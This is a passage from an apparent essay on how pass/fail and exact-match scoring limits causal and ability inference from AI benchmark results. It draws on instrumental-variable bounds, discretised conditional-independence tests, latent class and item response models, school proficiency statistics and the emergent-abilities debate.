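Suppose the code helps. If nobody used it, at most 34% would pass, because 34% passed in the group without the offer, where some developers used the code. At least 18% would pass, because 18 developers in that group passed without it. If everybody used the code, at least 46% would pass, which is the rate in the group with the offer, and at most 70%, because 30 developers in that group used it and still failed. The code therefore raises the pass rate by between 12 (46 - 34) and 52 (70 - 18) percentage points.

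We can rule out harm. If the code only ever did harm, at least 46% of developers would pass without it. But 62 of the 100 developers without the offer failed without using the code, so at most 38 of them could have passed without it. We therefore know the direction of the effect, but the range would still be 12 to 52 even with a million more developers.

The usual method in economics, two-stage least squares, would still produce a single number. The offer raised the pass rate by 12 percentage points and the use of the code by 50, so the estimate is 12/0.5, or 24 points. Under some further assumptions, this is the average effect among developers who used the code only because of the offer. Chesher and Rosen accept the estimate for that purpose but warn that the average effect across all developers can be quite different.

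Chesher found that the range of possible effects typically shrinks as the number of outcome levels increases, and Chesher and Smolinski (2009), in *IV models of ordered choice*, calculated how fast it shrinks. With a continuous outcome, an instrument can identify the effect exactly, as Chesher (2009) notes in *Single equation endogenous binary response models*. Converting a continuous score to pass/fail can therefore leave only a range for an effect that could have been identified exactly.

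The strength of the instrument also matters. Chesher and Rosen applied their bounds to census data on 254,654 American mothers with at least two children to study how having a third child affected whether a woman worked for pay. Their first instrument, whether the first two children were of the same sex, was weak, since 41% of mothers with two boys or two girls had a third child, compared with 35% of the others. The resulting bounds didn't settle whether a third child raised or lowered employment. The second instrument was whether the second birth produced twins, which guarantees a third child. With it, the bounds showed that a third child lowered employment by between 5 and 25 percentage points.

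Researchers can get a single estimate instead of a wide range by assuming more about how the cause arose, for example how developers decided whether to use the code. Chesher (2009) calls the identifying power of models with these extra assumptions fragile, because researchers are left with the wide range again if the assumptions fail. The problem persists with ordered outcomes. In *Estimating Endogenous Effects on Ordinal Outcomes*, Chesher, Rosen and Siddique (2025) studied an American housing voucher experiment in which people rated their own well-being. The estimated benefit of living in a less poor neighbourhood was sensitive to the equation the analyst chose for neighbourhood poverty.

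### A chain that looks like a direct link

Data can sometimes show whether one variable affects another directly or only through a third. Let A be the amount of code in a model's training data, B its score for debugging and C its score for writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Suppose code improves debugging, debugging improves exploit writing, and nothing else links the three. Among models with exactly the same debugging score, knowing the amount of code then doesn't help predict the exploit-writing score. Statisticians call A and C conditionally independent given B.

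Many methods of causal discovery rely on this fact. They start by linking every pair of variables and remove a link whenever the two variables are independent given some of the others. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) points out that grouping the scores changes the hypothesis being tested. The analyst wants to know whether A and C are independent given B, but tests whether the grouped versions are.

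Suppose all three variables follow bell curves, with correlations of 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C. The partial correlation of A and C given B, which measures what remains of their relationship after we allow for B, is

(0.64 - 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 - 0.8²) = 0

Now split each variable at its median. For bell-curve variables, a correlation of r becomes (2/π) arcsin r, so the three correlations fall to 0.59, 0.59 and 0.44. The partial correlation becomes

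(0.44 - 0.59 × 0.59) / (1 - 0.59²) ≈ 0.14

An analyst with the split data will therefore tend to find a direct link between A and C that does not exist. With roughly 380 models, this false link has about an 80% chance of being statistically significant, and adding more models would raise that chance.

The false link arises in the same way as the false second cause in MacCallum and colleagues' example. Models that pass the debugging test still differ in debugging skill, and those with more code tend to be better at it. Here, among models that pass on B, 82% of those with above-median A also pass on C, compared with 68% of those with below-median A.

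Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, prove a general version of this result. If A, B and C are jointly normal and all related, and A and C are independent given B, they are no longer independent given a version of B with any finite number of levels. Splitting only the middle variable does more damage in our example than splitting all three, because A and C keep the detail that B has lost. We can calculate the false partial correlation when we divide B alone into equal-sized groups:

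| Levels of B | Partial correlation of A and C |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.07 |
| Not grouped | 0 |

A developer who believed the false link might conclude that code data teaches exploit writing by some route other than debugging, and look for safeguards against that nonexistent route. Averin and colleagues add that such errors spread, because discovery methods reuse each decision about a link when they work out the directions of other links. They also report that grouping can make the tests more stable in very small samples, though it often makes them miss weak, nonlinear relationships.

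Sun and colleagues also devised a correction, which recovers the right answer in our example from pass/fail data alone. It first uses each variable's pass rate to locate the cut-off on a bell curve. A pass rate of 50% puts it at the middle. It then takes the share of cases that pass on both of two variables and uses a formula, called a bridge equation, to find the correlation that would produce this share. In our example, 39.8% of models are above the median on both A and B, which happens only if the original correlation is 0.8. For A and C, the share is 36.1% and the original correlation is 0.64. The three recovered correlations give a partial correlation of 0, so the false link disappears.

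The 2024 method reduces every variable to two levels, even when the data have more. In *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025), Sun, Yao and colleagues use all the levels instead. Two variables with five levels each form a table of 25 cells, and each cell gives an equation for the same correlation. Combining these equations makes the estimate more precise.

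Both versions assume that the original scores are jointly normal, possibly after stretching each scale in a way that preserves order. This is a strong assumption for AI scores, because stretching can make each continuous score normal on its own but can't guarantee that the scores are jointly normal.

Analysts with graded scores also have to make assumptions to identify causes. Even with perfect data, tests of conditional independence can't distinguish a chain from A to C through B from the reverse chain, or from a case in which B causes both A and C. Averin and colleagues also cite a proof by Shah and Peters that a test of conditional independence can't detect real dependence if it keeps false alarms rare under every continuous distribution.

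### Hidden classes from right and wrong answers

Right-or-wrong marks on several questions can together reveal a lot. Suppose every AI model belongs to one of r hidden classes, such as those that have a skill and those that lack it. A latent class model assumes that, within a class, the answers to different questions are independent. The researcher wants to recover each class's size and its pass rate on each question.

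Pass/fail results on two questions are not enough to determine how a skill affects performance on each one. Suppose half of the models have the skill and pass each question 90% of the time, while the rest pass each question 10% of the time. Each question then has a pass rate of 50%, and 41% of models pass both. But the same figures would arise if every model with the skill passed question 1, every model without it failed, and the pass rates on question 2 were 82% with the skill and 18% without it.

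A third question of the same kind distinguishes the two cases. In the first case, 41% of models pass both questions in any pair. In the second case, question 3 would also need pass rates of 82% and 18% to match the figures for questions 1 and 3, but then only 35% of models would pass both 2 and 3.

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved the general result in 1977. Write each measurement as a table with one row per class, containing the probability of each answer. The Kruskal rank of the table is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent, which means that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If three measurements have ranks I₁, I₂ and I₃, the class sizes and answer probabilities are identifiable when

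I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

The names of the classes remain arbitrary. With two classes, a right-or-wrong question has rank 2 if the classes have different pass rates on it, so three such questions meet the condition, with 6 on each side. Two measurements are not enough because their two-way table can be broken down into classes in many ways, while a three-way table that meets the condition can be broken down in only one way.

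Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, extended the theorem to longer tests by sorting the questions into three groups. Three right-or-wrong questions have eight possible patterns of answers, so a group of three acts like one measurement with eight levels. A set of binary questions can in this way make up for the levels that each question lacks. For r classes, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 binary questions are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

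| Hidden classes | Right-or-wrong questions that are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 32 | 11 |

The result is generic, meaning it holds for all but a negligible set of parameter values. For instance, no data can separate two classes that have identical pass rates on every question. Allman and colleagues also describe an example from the statistician Leo Goodman which shows that parameter counts can be misleading. A model with three classes and four binary questions has 14 unknowns, fewer than the 15 free entries in the table of answers. But the set of tables the model can produce has only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of class sizes and pass rates lead to the same table.

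The researcher has to know the number of classes in advance and to believe that answers are independent within each class. AI tests can easily violate the second assumption. If two questions come from the same web page, models that saw the page in training may get both right whatever their skill. An analyst could then find a class of "skilled" models that is really the class of models that read the page. (Item response models make a similar independence assumption but replace the classes with a graded ability.)

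### Several skills and the links between them

A test usually draws on more than one skill. *Blessing of dependence* (Gu, 2022) models a test-taker as having or lacking each of several hidden skills, with each question testing only one skill. If only one question tests a skill, that question's pass rates are not identifiable. With three questions per skill, all of the model's parameters are identifiable.

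With two questions per skill, whether causes can be recovered depends on how the skills are related. If a skill is statistically independent of all the others, its two questions give only three free numbers for five unknowns (how common the skill is and two pass rates for each question). If it is related to another skill, the questions about that other skill carry information about it and can serve as the missing third measurement. Gu checked this by simulating 10,000 test-takers for each of 100 sets of parameters, and the estimates were worst where the skills were close to independent.

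Gu assumes that every combination of skills occurs. AI models have many related skills, and some may be too closely related for this assumption to hold. If every model that can plan can also debug, and vice versa, the two skills are indistinguishable in the data.

Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, study when the causal links among hidden skills are identifiable. In their model, a question can require several skills, and a measurement can be binary or graded. When the measurements are discrete, identifiability requires that each skill affect at least three measurements and that no other single skill affect all of the same measurements.

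They also give conditions that are sufficient when the number of skills is known. For K skills, the test must contain two separate sets of K questions. It must be possible to order each set so that the first question needs one skill and each later question needs exactly one new skill, and possibly some of the earlier ones. Together, the remaining questions must involve every skill, and the second of the necessary conditions must also hold. A test can meet these requirements with 2K + 1 questions, so seven might be enough for three skills.

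Lee and Gu tried this on simulated data with three skills, four binary measurements and four graded ones. The skills formed a chain, and the test met the conditions. Of the three possible links between skills, the method got an average of 0.57 wrong with 1,000 test-takers and 0.38 wrong with 10,000. When one skill affected too many of the measurements, the average rose from 1.46 to 1.66 as the sample grew by the same amount, so more data did not help. Even the smaller sample was far larger than the 92 models in Liu and colleagues' catalogue.

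Identifying the links does not always identify their directions. Lee and Gu recover the graph only up to Markov equivalence, so their method cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same conditional independences. They applied it to students' right and wrong answers to fraction subtraction problems and found three skills: finding a common denominator, writing a whole number as a fraction, and subtracting whole numbers. Every pair of skills was linked. There are six ways to draw the arrows between them without a loop, and all six are equivalent, so the answers could not show which skill led to which. The same limit applies to causal graphs that researchers fit to leaderboard scores, unless they add further assumptions.

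### Levels, measurements, interventions and assumptions

The number of hidden classes a tester can separate depends heavily on whether the cut-off is applied to each question or to the whole test. Under Allman and colleagues' formula, the 45 right-or-wrong marks from Anthropic's software test are in principle enough to separate four million hidden classes, so the number of models available would limit the analysis long before the number of questions did. A pass mark for the whole test leaves a single result, which can't separate even two classes, because one pass rate would have to determine three unknowns: the size of one class and the pass rate in each.

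The marks have to come from separate measurements. Three attempts by one model at the same problem are not independent within a class of models, because they share everything peculiar to that model and that problem. If the model always gives the same answer, the second and third attempts add no information.

Testers can also recover levels by using more than one cut-off. If they report what share of attempts completed at least one step, at least two steps and so on, a reader can reconstruct the distribution of the graded score. Allman and colleagues do something similar to prove their results for continuous measurements, cutting each scale into intervals and applying the theorem for discrete data.

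An intervention can make up for missing levels. If a developer decides at random which training runs include the code data, nothing confounds the comparison and the direction of causation is clear. The difference in pass rates then identifies the average effect on passing, without an instrument or a third level. Interventions can also test for a chain. If code data improves exploit writing only through debugging, changing the amount of code while holding debugging skill fixed should not affect exploit writing. The developer would have to hold the skill itself fixed, because models that all pass a debugging test still have the differences in skill that produced the false link.

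Without an intervention, more depends on the modelling assumptions, which are harder to check with fewer levels. The correction by Sun and colleagues describes a pair of pass/fail variables with two cut-offs and one correlation. These three unknowns match the three free entries of a two-by-two table, so the model fits perfectly whether or not the original scores were jointly normal. With three levels per variable, the model has four cut-offs and one correlation for eight free entries, so a bad fit can indicate that the assumption of joint normality is wrong.

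## Recovering graded ability from right and wrong answers

Latent class models sort AI models into a few hidden groups. Item response theory uses the same table of right and wrong answers to estimate a graded ability for each model. Scoring each question as right or wrong need not prevent causal attribution, mainly because this theory can combine marks on many questions of varying difficulty to recover much of the information lost in each mark. Large school assessments such as PISA rely on the theory, and *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews its mathematics.

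### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

P = e^(θ - b) / (1 + e^(θ - b))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is 1 higher, and an 88% chance when it is 2 higher.

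The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each question, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability:

P = e^(a(θ - b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ - b)))

Two questions can both have difficulty 1 but differ in discrimination. If a question's discrimination is 0.5, a model of ability -1 has a 27% chance of answering it correctly and a model of ability 1 has a 50% chance. If its discrimination is 2, the chances are 2% and 50%, so a right answer is much stronger evidence of high ability.

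The score Z used earlier is here the model's ability plus noise. Each question's difficulty b is a separate cut-off t on the same scale, and the model answers correctly when Z > b. A question's discrimination a depends on the noise, and is about 1.7/s if the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. One mark shows only whether Z was above or below one cut-off, but we can estimate the model's ability fairly closely from many questions whose difficulties are spread along the scale. METR's time horizons come from a related statistical model that uses the time a human needs for a task as a stand-in for its difficulty.

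Analysts can estimate the difficulties from the answers alone. They start with rough ability estimates based on each model's total, find the difficulties and discriminations that best explain the answers, use those to improve the ability estimates, and repeat until the values settle. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) used this kind of procedure on the answers of 2,211 language models to six benchmarks, the largest with 12,032 questions. As with hidden classes, the method assumes that a model's answers to different questions are independent once we know its ability.

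### Two models with the same total

Suppose two AI models each get two of four questions right:

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | 0.5 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | -1 | 2 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Wrong | Right |

The Rasch model treats all questions as equally discriminating, so its ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, and models A and B both get 0. The two-parameter model weights each right answer by the question's discrimination, which gives A a weighted total of 1 (0.5 + 0.5) and B a weighted total of 4 (2 + 2). The estimated ability is the value at which the expected weighted total equals the observed one, which is about -1.4 for A and 1.4 for B.

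Each of these estimates has a standard error of about 1, so four questions are only weak evidence that B is better. Forty questions of the same kinds would reduce the error to about 0.3. A tester who looks at the individual answers, not just the total, may also notice that a model keeps failing easy, discriminating questions and passing hard ones, and wonder whether it guessed or was trained on some of the answers.

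### The origin and unit of the scale

Even unlimited answers leave the scale's origin and unit undetermined. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change θ - b, so every probability stays the same. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore set both by convention. For example, *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* (2022) makes the difficulties sum to zero, while many analyses give the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

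Standardising ability on the tested models affects how large a cause appears. Suppose a training change raises a model's ability by 1 on a scale where the tested models have a standard deviation of 1. If the tester adds enough very weak and very strong models to double the standard deviation, and then standardises again, the same change raises ability by only 0.5. Comparing effect sizes between two studies therefore requires putting their results on one scale, for instance by including some of the same questions in both.

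Within one study, the ratio between two gains depends on the formula but not on the origin or the unit. If we write x for e^θ and y for e^b, the Rasch formula becomes x/(x + y). The probabilities stay the same, but abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so two equal steps become unequal. Lewis sees this weakness in ability scales. The order of the models is safer, since Qu and colleagues prove that any two solutions with the same probabilities rank the models the same way.

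### Several abilities and their names

A test may draw on more than one ability. With two, each question has a weight for each ability, and the logarithm of the odds of a right answer is

d + a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂

where d sets how easy the question is. The answers now fail to determine something else, which is the direction of the axes. In the table below, the right-hand column describes the same two models and two questions as the middle one, after a rotation of 45 degrees:

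| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Model M's abilities | 2 and 0 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Model N's abilities | 0 and 2 | 1.41 and -1.41 |
| Question X's weights | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Question Y's weights | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and -0.71 |

In both columns, multiplying abilities by weights and adding gives M a 2 on question X and a 0 on question Y, and gives N a 0 on X and a 2 on Y. On the original axes, M has one skill and N has another. On the rotated axes, M and N are equally good at a general skill and differ in a second skill that helps with X and hurts with Y. If the abilities follow independent bell curves, an analyst can't use the answers to choose between these descriptions, however many answers there are. The analyst might sensibly reject the rotated axes because a skill shouldn't make any question harder, but that assumption doesn't come from the answers.

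This problem does not arise in Gu's model because its skills are yes-or-no, and a weighted mixture of two such skills is not itself a yes-or-no skill. For graded abilities, Chen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a table called a Q-matrix that lists which questions measure which abilities. The table is often based on the test's design, and all weights for pairs it doesn't list are set to zero. In their example, questions 1 to 3 measure one ability and questions 3 to 5 measure another. Rotating the axes would give some questions a nonzero weight where the table requires a zero, so the axes are fixed. Without such a table, an analyst can look for the rotation that makes as many weights as possible zero, but this assumes that most questions need few abilities.

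*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-matrix to estimate 35 mathematical abilities for each of 41 language models from right-or-wrong answers. A language model proposed the names of the abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and experts revised the list, so the names did not come from the answers. The language model then assigned the abilities to the questions, and experts checked a 10% sample.

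Nineteen of the abilities had more than ten questions in each of three benchmarks. For 14 of those, the models' estimated abilities correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. This is evidence that the estimates reflect something stable about the models, but not that an ability such as algebra is a separate skill. If some models were better at all mathematics, the estimates for every ability would also agree across benchmarks.

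The shared cause of a set of right answers may not be a capability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) mentions formatting quirks and test questions that leaked into the training data as other possible explanations. Studies that extract a few factors from many models' scores also have to justify the names they give those factors.

### Combining marks with answer probabilities

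Item response theory can use graded responses as well as marks. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined right-or-wrong marks with the probabilities that language models gave to the correct options. Let q be a response, either a probability or a mark of 0 or 1, and let μ be the chance of a right answer under the two-parameter model. Each response adds

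-[q log μ + (1 - q) log(1 - μ)]

to a total, and the method looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the total as small as possible. A probability of 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a right answer and three-tenths of a wrong one. For this to work, probabilities and marks must have the same average for a given model and question, though they can vary by different amounts.

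Pass/fail marks vary more than the probabilities of a correct answer. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, its marks have a standard deviation of 0.5. In their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu gave probabilities with the same average a standard deviation of 0.11, guided by earlier measurements of how much such probabilities fluctuate across repeated queries. The advantage they found therefore depends partly on the standard deviation they chose.

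The main simulation had 100 models and 100 questions, with five responses of each available kind for every model and question. Abilities came from a standard normal distribution, difficulties from the range -2 to 2 and discriminations from 0.5 to 2. Takayama and Shimizu compared the estimates with the true values over 100 simulated datasets. Probabilities alone gave the smallest errors, followed by both probabilities and marks for every model, then probabilities for half of the models and marks for the other half, and finally marks alone. Using both gave larger errors than using probabilities alone even though it involved twice as many responses.

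In further simulations, Takayama and Shimizu added models to an existing group of 100. When the original group had only right-or-wrong marks, adding 50 models with probabilities reduced uncertainty about the questions slightly more than adding 100 models with marks. When the original group had probabilities, adding models with marks at first made the estimates of difficulty and discrimination worse. The method gives every response equal weight, so noisy marks can dilute precise probabilities. They suggest weighting responses according to how much they vary.

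They then applied the method to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One public leaderboard supplied probabilities for 6,465 models, another supplied marks for 57, and a further 22 models appeared on both. For those 22, we can compare the typical standard errors of the ability estimates, measured in standard deviations of ability among the models with probabilities:

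| Responses used | Typical standard error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 0.126 |
| Marks only | 0.502 |
| Both | 0.175 |

These figures assume that each question's difficulty and discrimination are known. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a tester with only right-or-wrong marks would need about 16 times as many questions to match the error of a tester with the probabilities.

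The marks also tended to give the same models higher ability estimates than the probabilities did. A model that puts a probability of 0.6 on the correct option of every question has an average probability of 0.6, but it gets every question right if it always chooses the most probable option. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities to marks in this way, the resulting accuracy was much closer to that on the other leaderboard. The method's assumption that the two kinds of response have the same average therefore did not hold. A tester who scored one version of a model by probabilities and the next by marks could mistake the change of scoring for a gain in ability.

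A single ability estimate can also leave out much of the information in the MMLU data. About a quarter of the questions (3,697) had an estimated discrimination of zero, so they did not help separate the models on the fitted scale. In high school government and politics, models derived from Mistral, a French company's language model, tended to have higher average probabilities than other models with the same estimated ability. The difference almost vanished when Takayama and Shimizu weighted the questions by discrimination, but they point out that this follows from how the method calculates ability. It does not show that Mistral-derived models answer like the others, and keeping only the ability estimates would hide a difference that may come from training.

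Pass/fail scoring can also make a test seem to measure more abilities than it does. In another simulation, one ability determined every model's chance of a right answer. The strongest component in the correlations between questions accounted for all of the variation when the data were exact probabilities, but only about 49% when they were right-or-wrong marks. An analyst with only the marks could mistake the remaining variation for further skills.

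### Models that give no usable probability

Testers can't get usable probabilities for the correct option from many of the models they most want to measure. Some companies don't release these probabilities. Reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps before answering, so the probability of the correct option immediately after the question either isn't available or doesn't reflect how the model normally answers. The probability of the final answer after those steps depends on the particular reasoning the model wrote.

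A tester can instead run the model repeatedly and record its pass rate on each question. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to the simulation's 0.11 would take about 21 independent attempts per question. The extra attempts measure that one model more precisely, but they add no new models from which to estimate the questions' difficulties and discriminations.

In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use another graded signal, the length of a model's written reasoning. They tested more than 80 openly available models on four sets of mathematics problems and found that more capable models tended to write longer reasoning. They estimate this correlation and use length to refine the ability estimates, which predicted performance on unseen questions better than estimates based only on right and wrong answers. This is risky for attribution. If a developer trains a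 model to write more without improving its mathematics, the method may raise its estimated ability because other models that write at length are good at mathematics.

### What a test-level pass mark leaves

When testers publish only whether a model passed the whole test, nobody can weight its answers, estimate the difficulty of the questions or check for suspicious patterns. With a pass mark of two out of four, for example, models A and B above would have the same published result, a pass.

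If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 45-question test like Anthropic's, and every question has a discrimination of 1, the 45 marks estimate its ability with a standard error of about 0.3. A single "fail" for the whole test sets no lower limit on its ability. Separate marks also set no lower limit if the model gets every question wrong, which can easily happen on tests of dangerous capabilities. The tester then needs easier questions, or credit for partial progress, to learn how far below the test's level the model is.

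American schools show on a large scale what happens when people study causes with test-level pass marks. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, most states judged schools by the percentage of pupils who scored above a cut-off for "proficiency", and many published little else. A 2007 report found that the averages and standard deviations needed to compare Black and white pupils were available in only 24 states for reading and 25 for mathematics.

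Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, criticised these percentages because the gap between two groups depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. Group A averages 60 in the first year and group B averages 50. Both then improve by 5 points, so the gap between the averages is 10 in both years. The gap in the percentage of proficient pupils can nevertheless narrow, stay the same or widen:

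| Cut-off | Proficient in year 1 (A, B) | Gap | Proficient in year 2 (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84%, 50% | 34 points | 93%, 69% | 24 points |
| 57.5 | 60%, 23% | 37 points | 77%, 40% | 37 points |
| 70 | 16%, 2% | 14 points | 31%, 7% | 24 points |

The gap in pass rates is widest when the cut-off is midway between the two groups' averages, as Ho and Reardon (2012) note in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*. As both groups improve, the midpoint moves away from a low cut-off and towards a high one. A high cut-off can therefore make a narrowing gap appear to widen. If group A had gained 4 points and group B 6, the gap between the averages would have narrowed from 10 to 8 points, but the gap in pass rates at a cut-off of 70 would have widened from 14 to 19 percentage points.

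The changing gaps in the table are the same kind of false interaction that two equal training changes produced earlier. For example, group A could be models trained on a code dataset, and group B similar models trained without it. If both groups get more computing power in the second year, the code seems to become less useful on an easy test and more useful on a hard one.

If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an analyst can undo the distortion by converting each percentage to a position on the curve. Ho and Reardon give an example from a national reading test, in which 67% of white pupils and 31% of Black pupils scored above the "Basic" cut-off. This puts the white average 0.44 standard deviations above the cut-off and the Black average 0.50 below it, a gap of about 0.94. But real scores often violate the assumption. On the national tests, trends calculated this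 way still differed greatly between cut-offs.

More cut-offs make it easier to recover graded ability. States often reported the percentages of pupils in four categories, which gives three cut-offs. Ho and Reardon used such data to estimate how often a random pupil from one group would outscore a random pupil from another, a measure that depends only on the order of the scores. Of the six methods they tested, three gave results close to those from the full scores.

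A pass mark can also change what people do. In a later project, *Beyond the Bubble*, Ho cites growing evidence that schools concentrated on pupils just below the cut-off, who then made disproportionate gains. A rising pass rate could therefore come from teachers changing whom they helped rather than from better teaching for everyone. An AI developer who works hardest on models or tasks just short of a pass mark could produce a similar rise.

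### From measured ability to its cause

Officials often cited rising proficiency rates as evidence that their reforms worked, but the Shanker Institute's *If Your Evidence Is Changes In Proficiency Rates* argues that such changes are not valid evidence of a policy's effect. Average scores would not have been enough to establish that effect either, because a school's average can also rise when different pupils enrol. Similarly, ability estimates may show that one AI model is more capable than another, but they don't identify the cause, because the two models may differ in size, data and many other training factors.

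A controlled training experiment can use ability estimates as its outcome, but the comparison assumes that the factor being tested doesn't make some questions easier or harder relative to others. Suppose that all the questions on a test have a difficulty of 0 and a model with an ability of 0 gets half of them right. The developer then trains it on material that contains the answers to half of the questions. It now gets all of those right and still gets half of the others right, for a total of 75%, so its estimated ability under the Rasch model rises from 0 to 1.1.

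The developer could see from the marks on individual questions, but not from the total, that the whole gain came from one half of the test. To find out whether the model had memorised leaked answers or learned the topics in that half, the developer would also have to search the training data for the answers, write new questions on the same topics, or train another version without the material.

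## Re-scored benchmarks and the dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers can see how a scoring rule affects real results by scoring the same model outputs again with another rule. Any difference must then come from the scoring. Most such studies are part of a dispute over emergent abilities, which larger models seem to acquire suddenly.

### The claim of 2022

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters), and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10²² operations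 did no better than guessing, while some with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Because the smaller models' scores showed no sign of the later improvement, Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from those scores.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" had already considered whether exact-match scoring was hiding a series of small gains. But it called this an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label.

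### Exact match on a long answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that steady improvement can look like a jump. They start from the observation that a model's loss on each token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one) falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters, suppose the loss is (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

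p = exp(-(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. If the answer has L tokens, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the probability of an exact match is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Probability that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
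| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Going from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49 percentage points to the exact-match score by removing one and a half errors per answer, whereas going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors and adds 11 points.

Even the exact-match curve has no break, since p^L is a smooth function of p. It appears to jump partly because it is steep and partly because the data are limited. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on about nine out of ten 100-question tests. If the data also include only one or two large models, the intermediate scores between failure and success are missing.

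Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. If errors tend to occur together, exact match is higher than p^L. In the extreme case, where the tokens of an answer are either all right or all wrong, exact match equals p at any length and the distortion disappears. Researchers therefore need to check how much of a real jump the formula explains.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision models

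The first check used the four GPT-3 models that the public could query, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on targets of four or five digits seemed to jump as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer), the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was sometimes exactly right. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer, as p^L predicts. The evidence for smoothness is limited because there were only four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a sudden change could lie anywhere between those two sizes.

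The second check covered BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on any task. Exact match and right-or-wrong marks on multiple-choice questions accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric, because a metric used on most tasks would account for most of the reported jumps anyway. But BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the other metrics seldom showed a jump. Some jumps may also have been due to chance, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations in which one could appear.

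Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo re-scored LaMDA's outputs, which were available, on tasks where its performance had jumped. When they replaced the right-or-wrong marks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

They then deliberately created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a cut-off such as 0.003, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. Networks that read handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a sequence of images counted as correct only if the network identified every character in it. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they don't show that scoring rules created the jumps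 reported in language models.

In the first preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. They weakened this claim in the published version, writing that the choice of metric may be responsible for some emergent abilities and that language models may have others that are genuine.

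Jason Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine, that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. That is a good reason to report exact match, but it does not show that something sudden happened in the model or its training.

### Rare successes in small models

A tester can also keep the pass/fail rule and make many more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers from a model until one or two passed, up to about 100,000 attempts per question. They estimated the pass rate by dividing the number of passes by the number of attempts. An estimate from one pass is rough and on average too high, but testers can use it to distinguish a model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 5,000.

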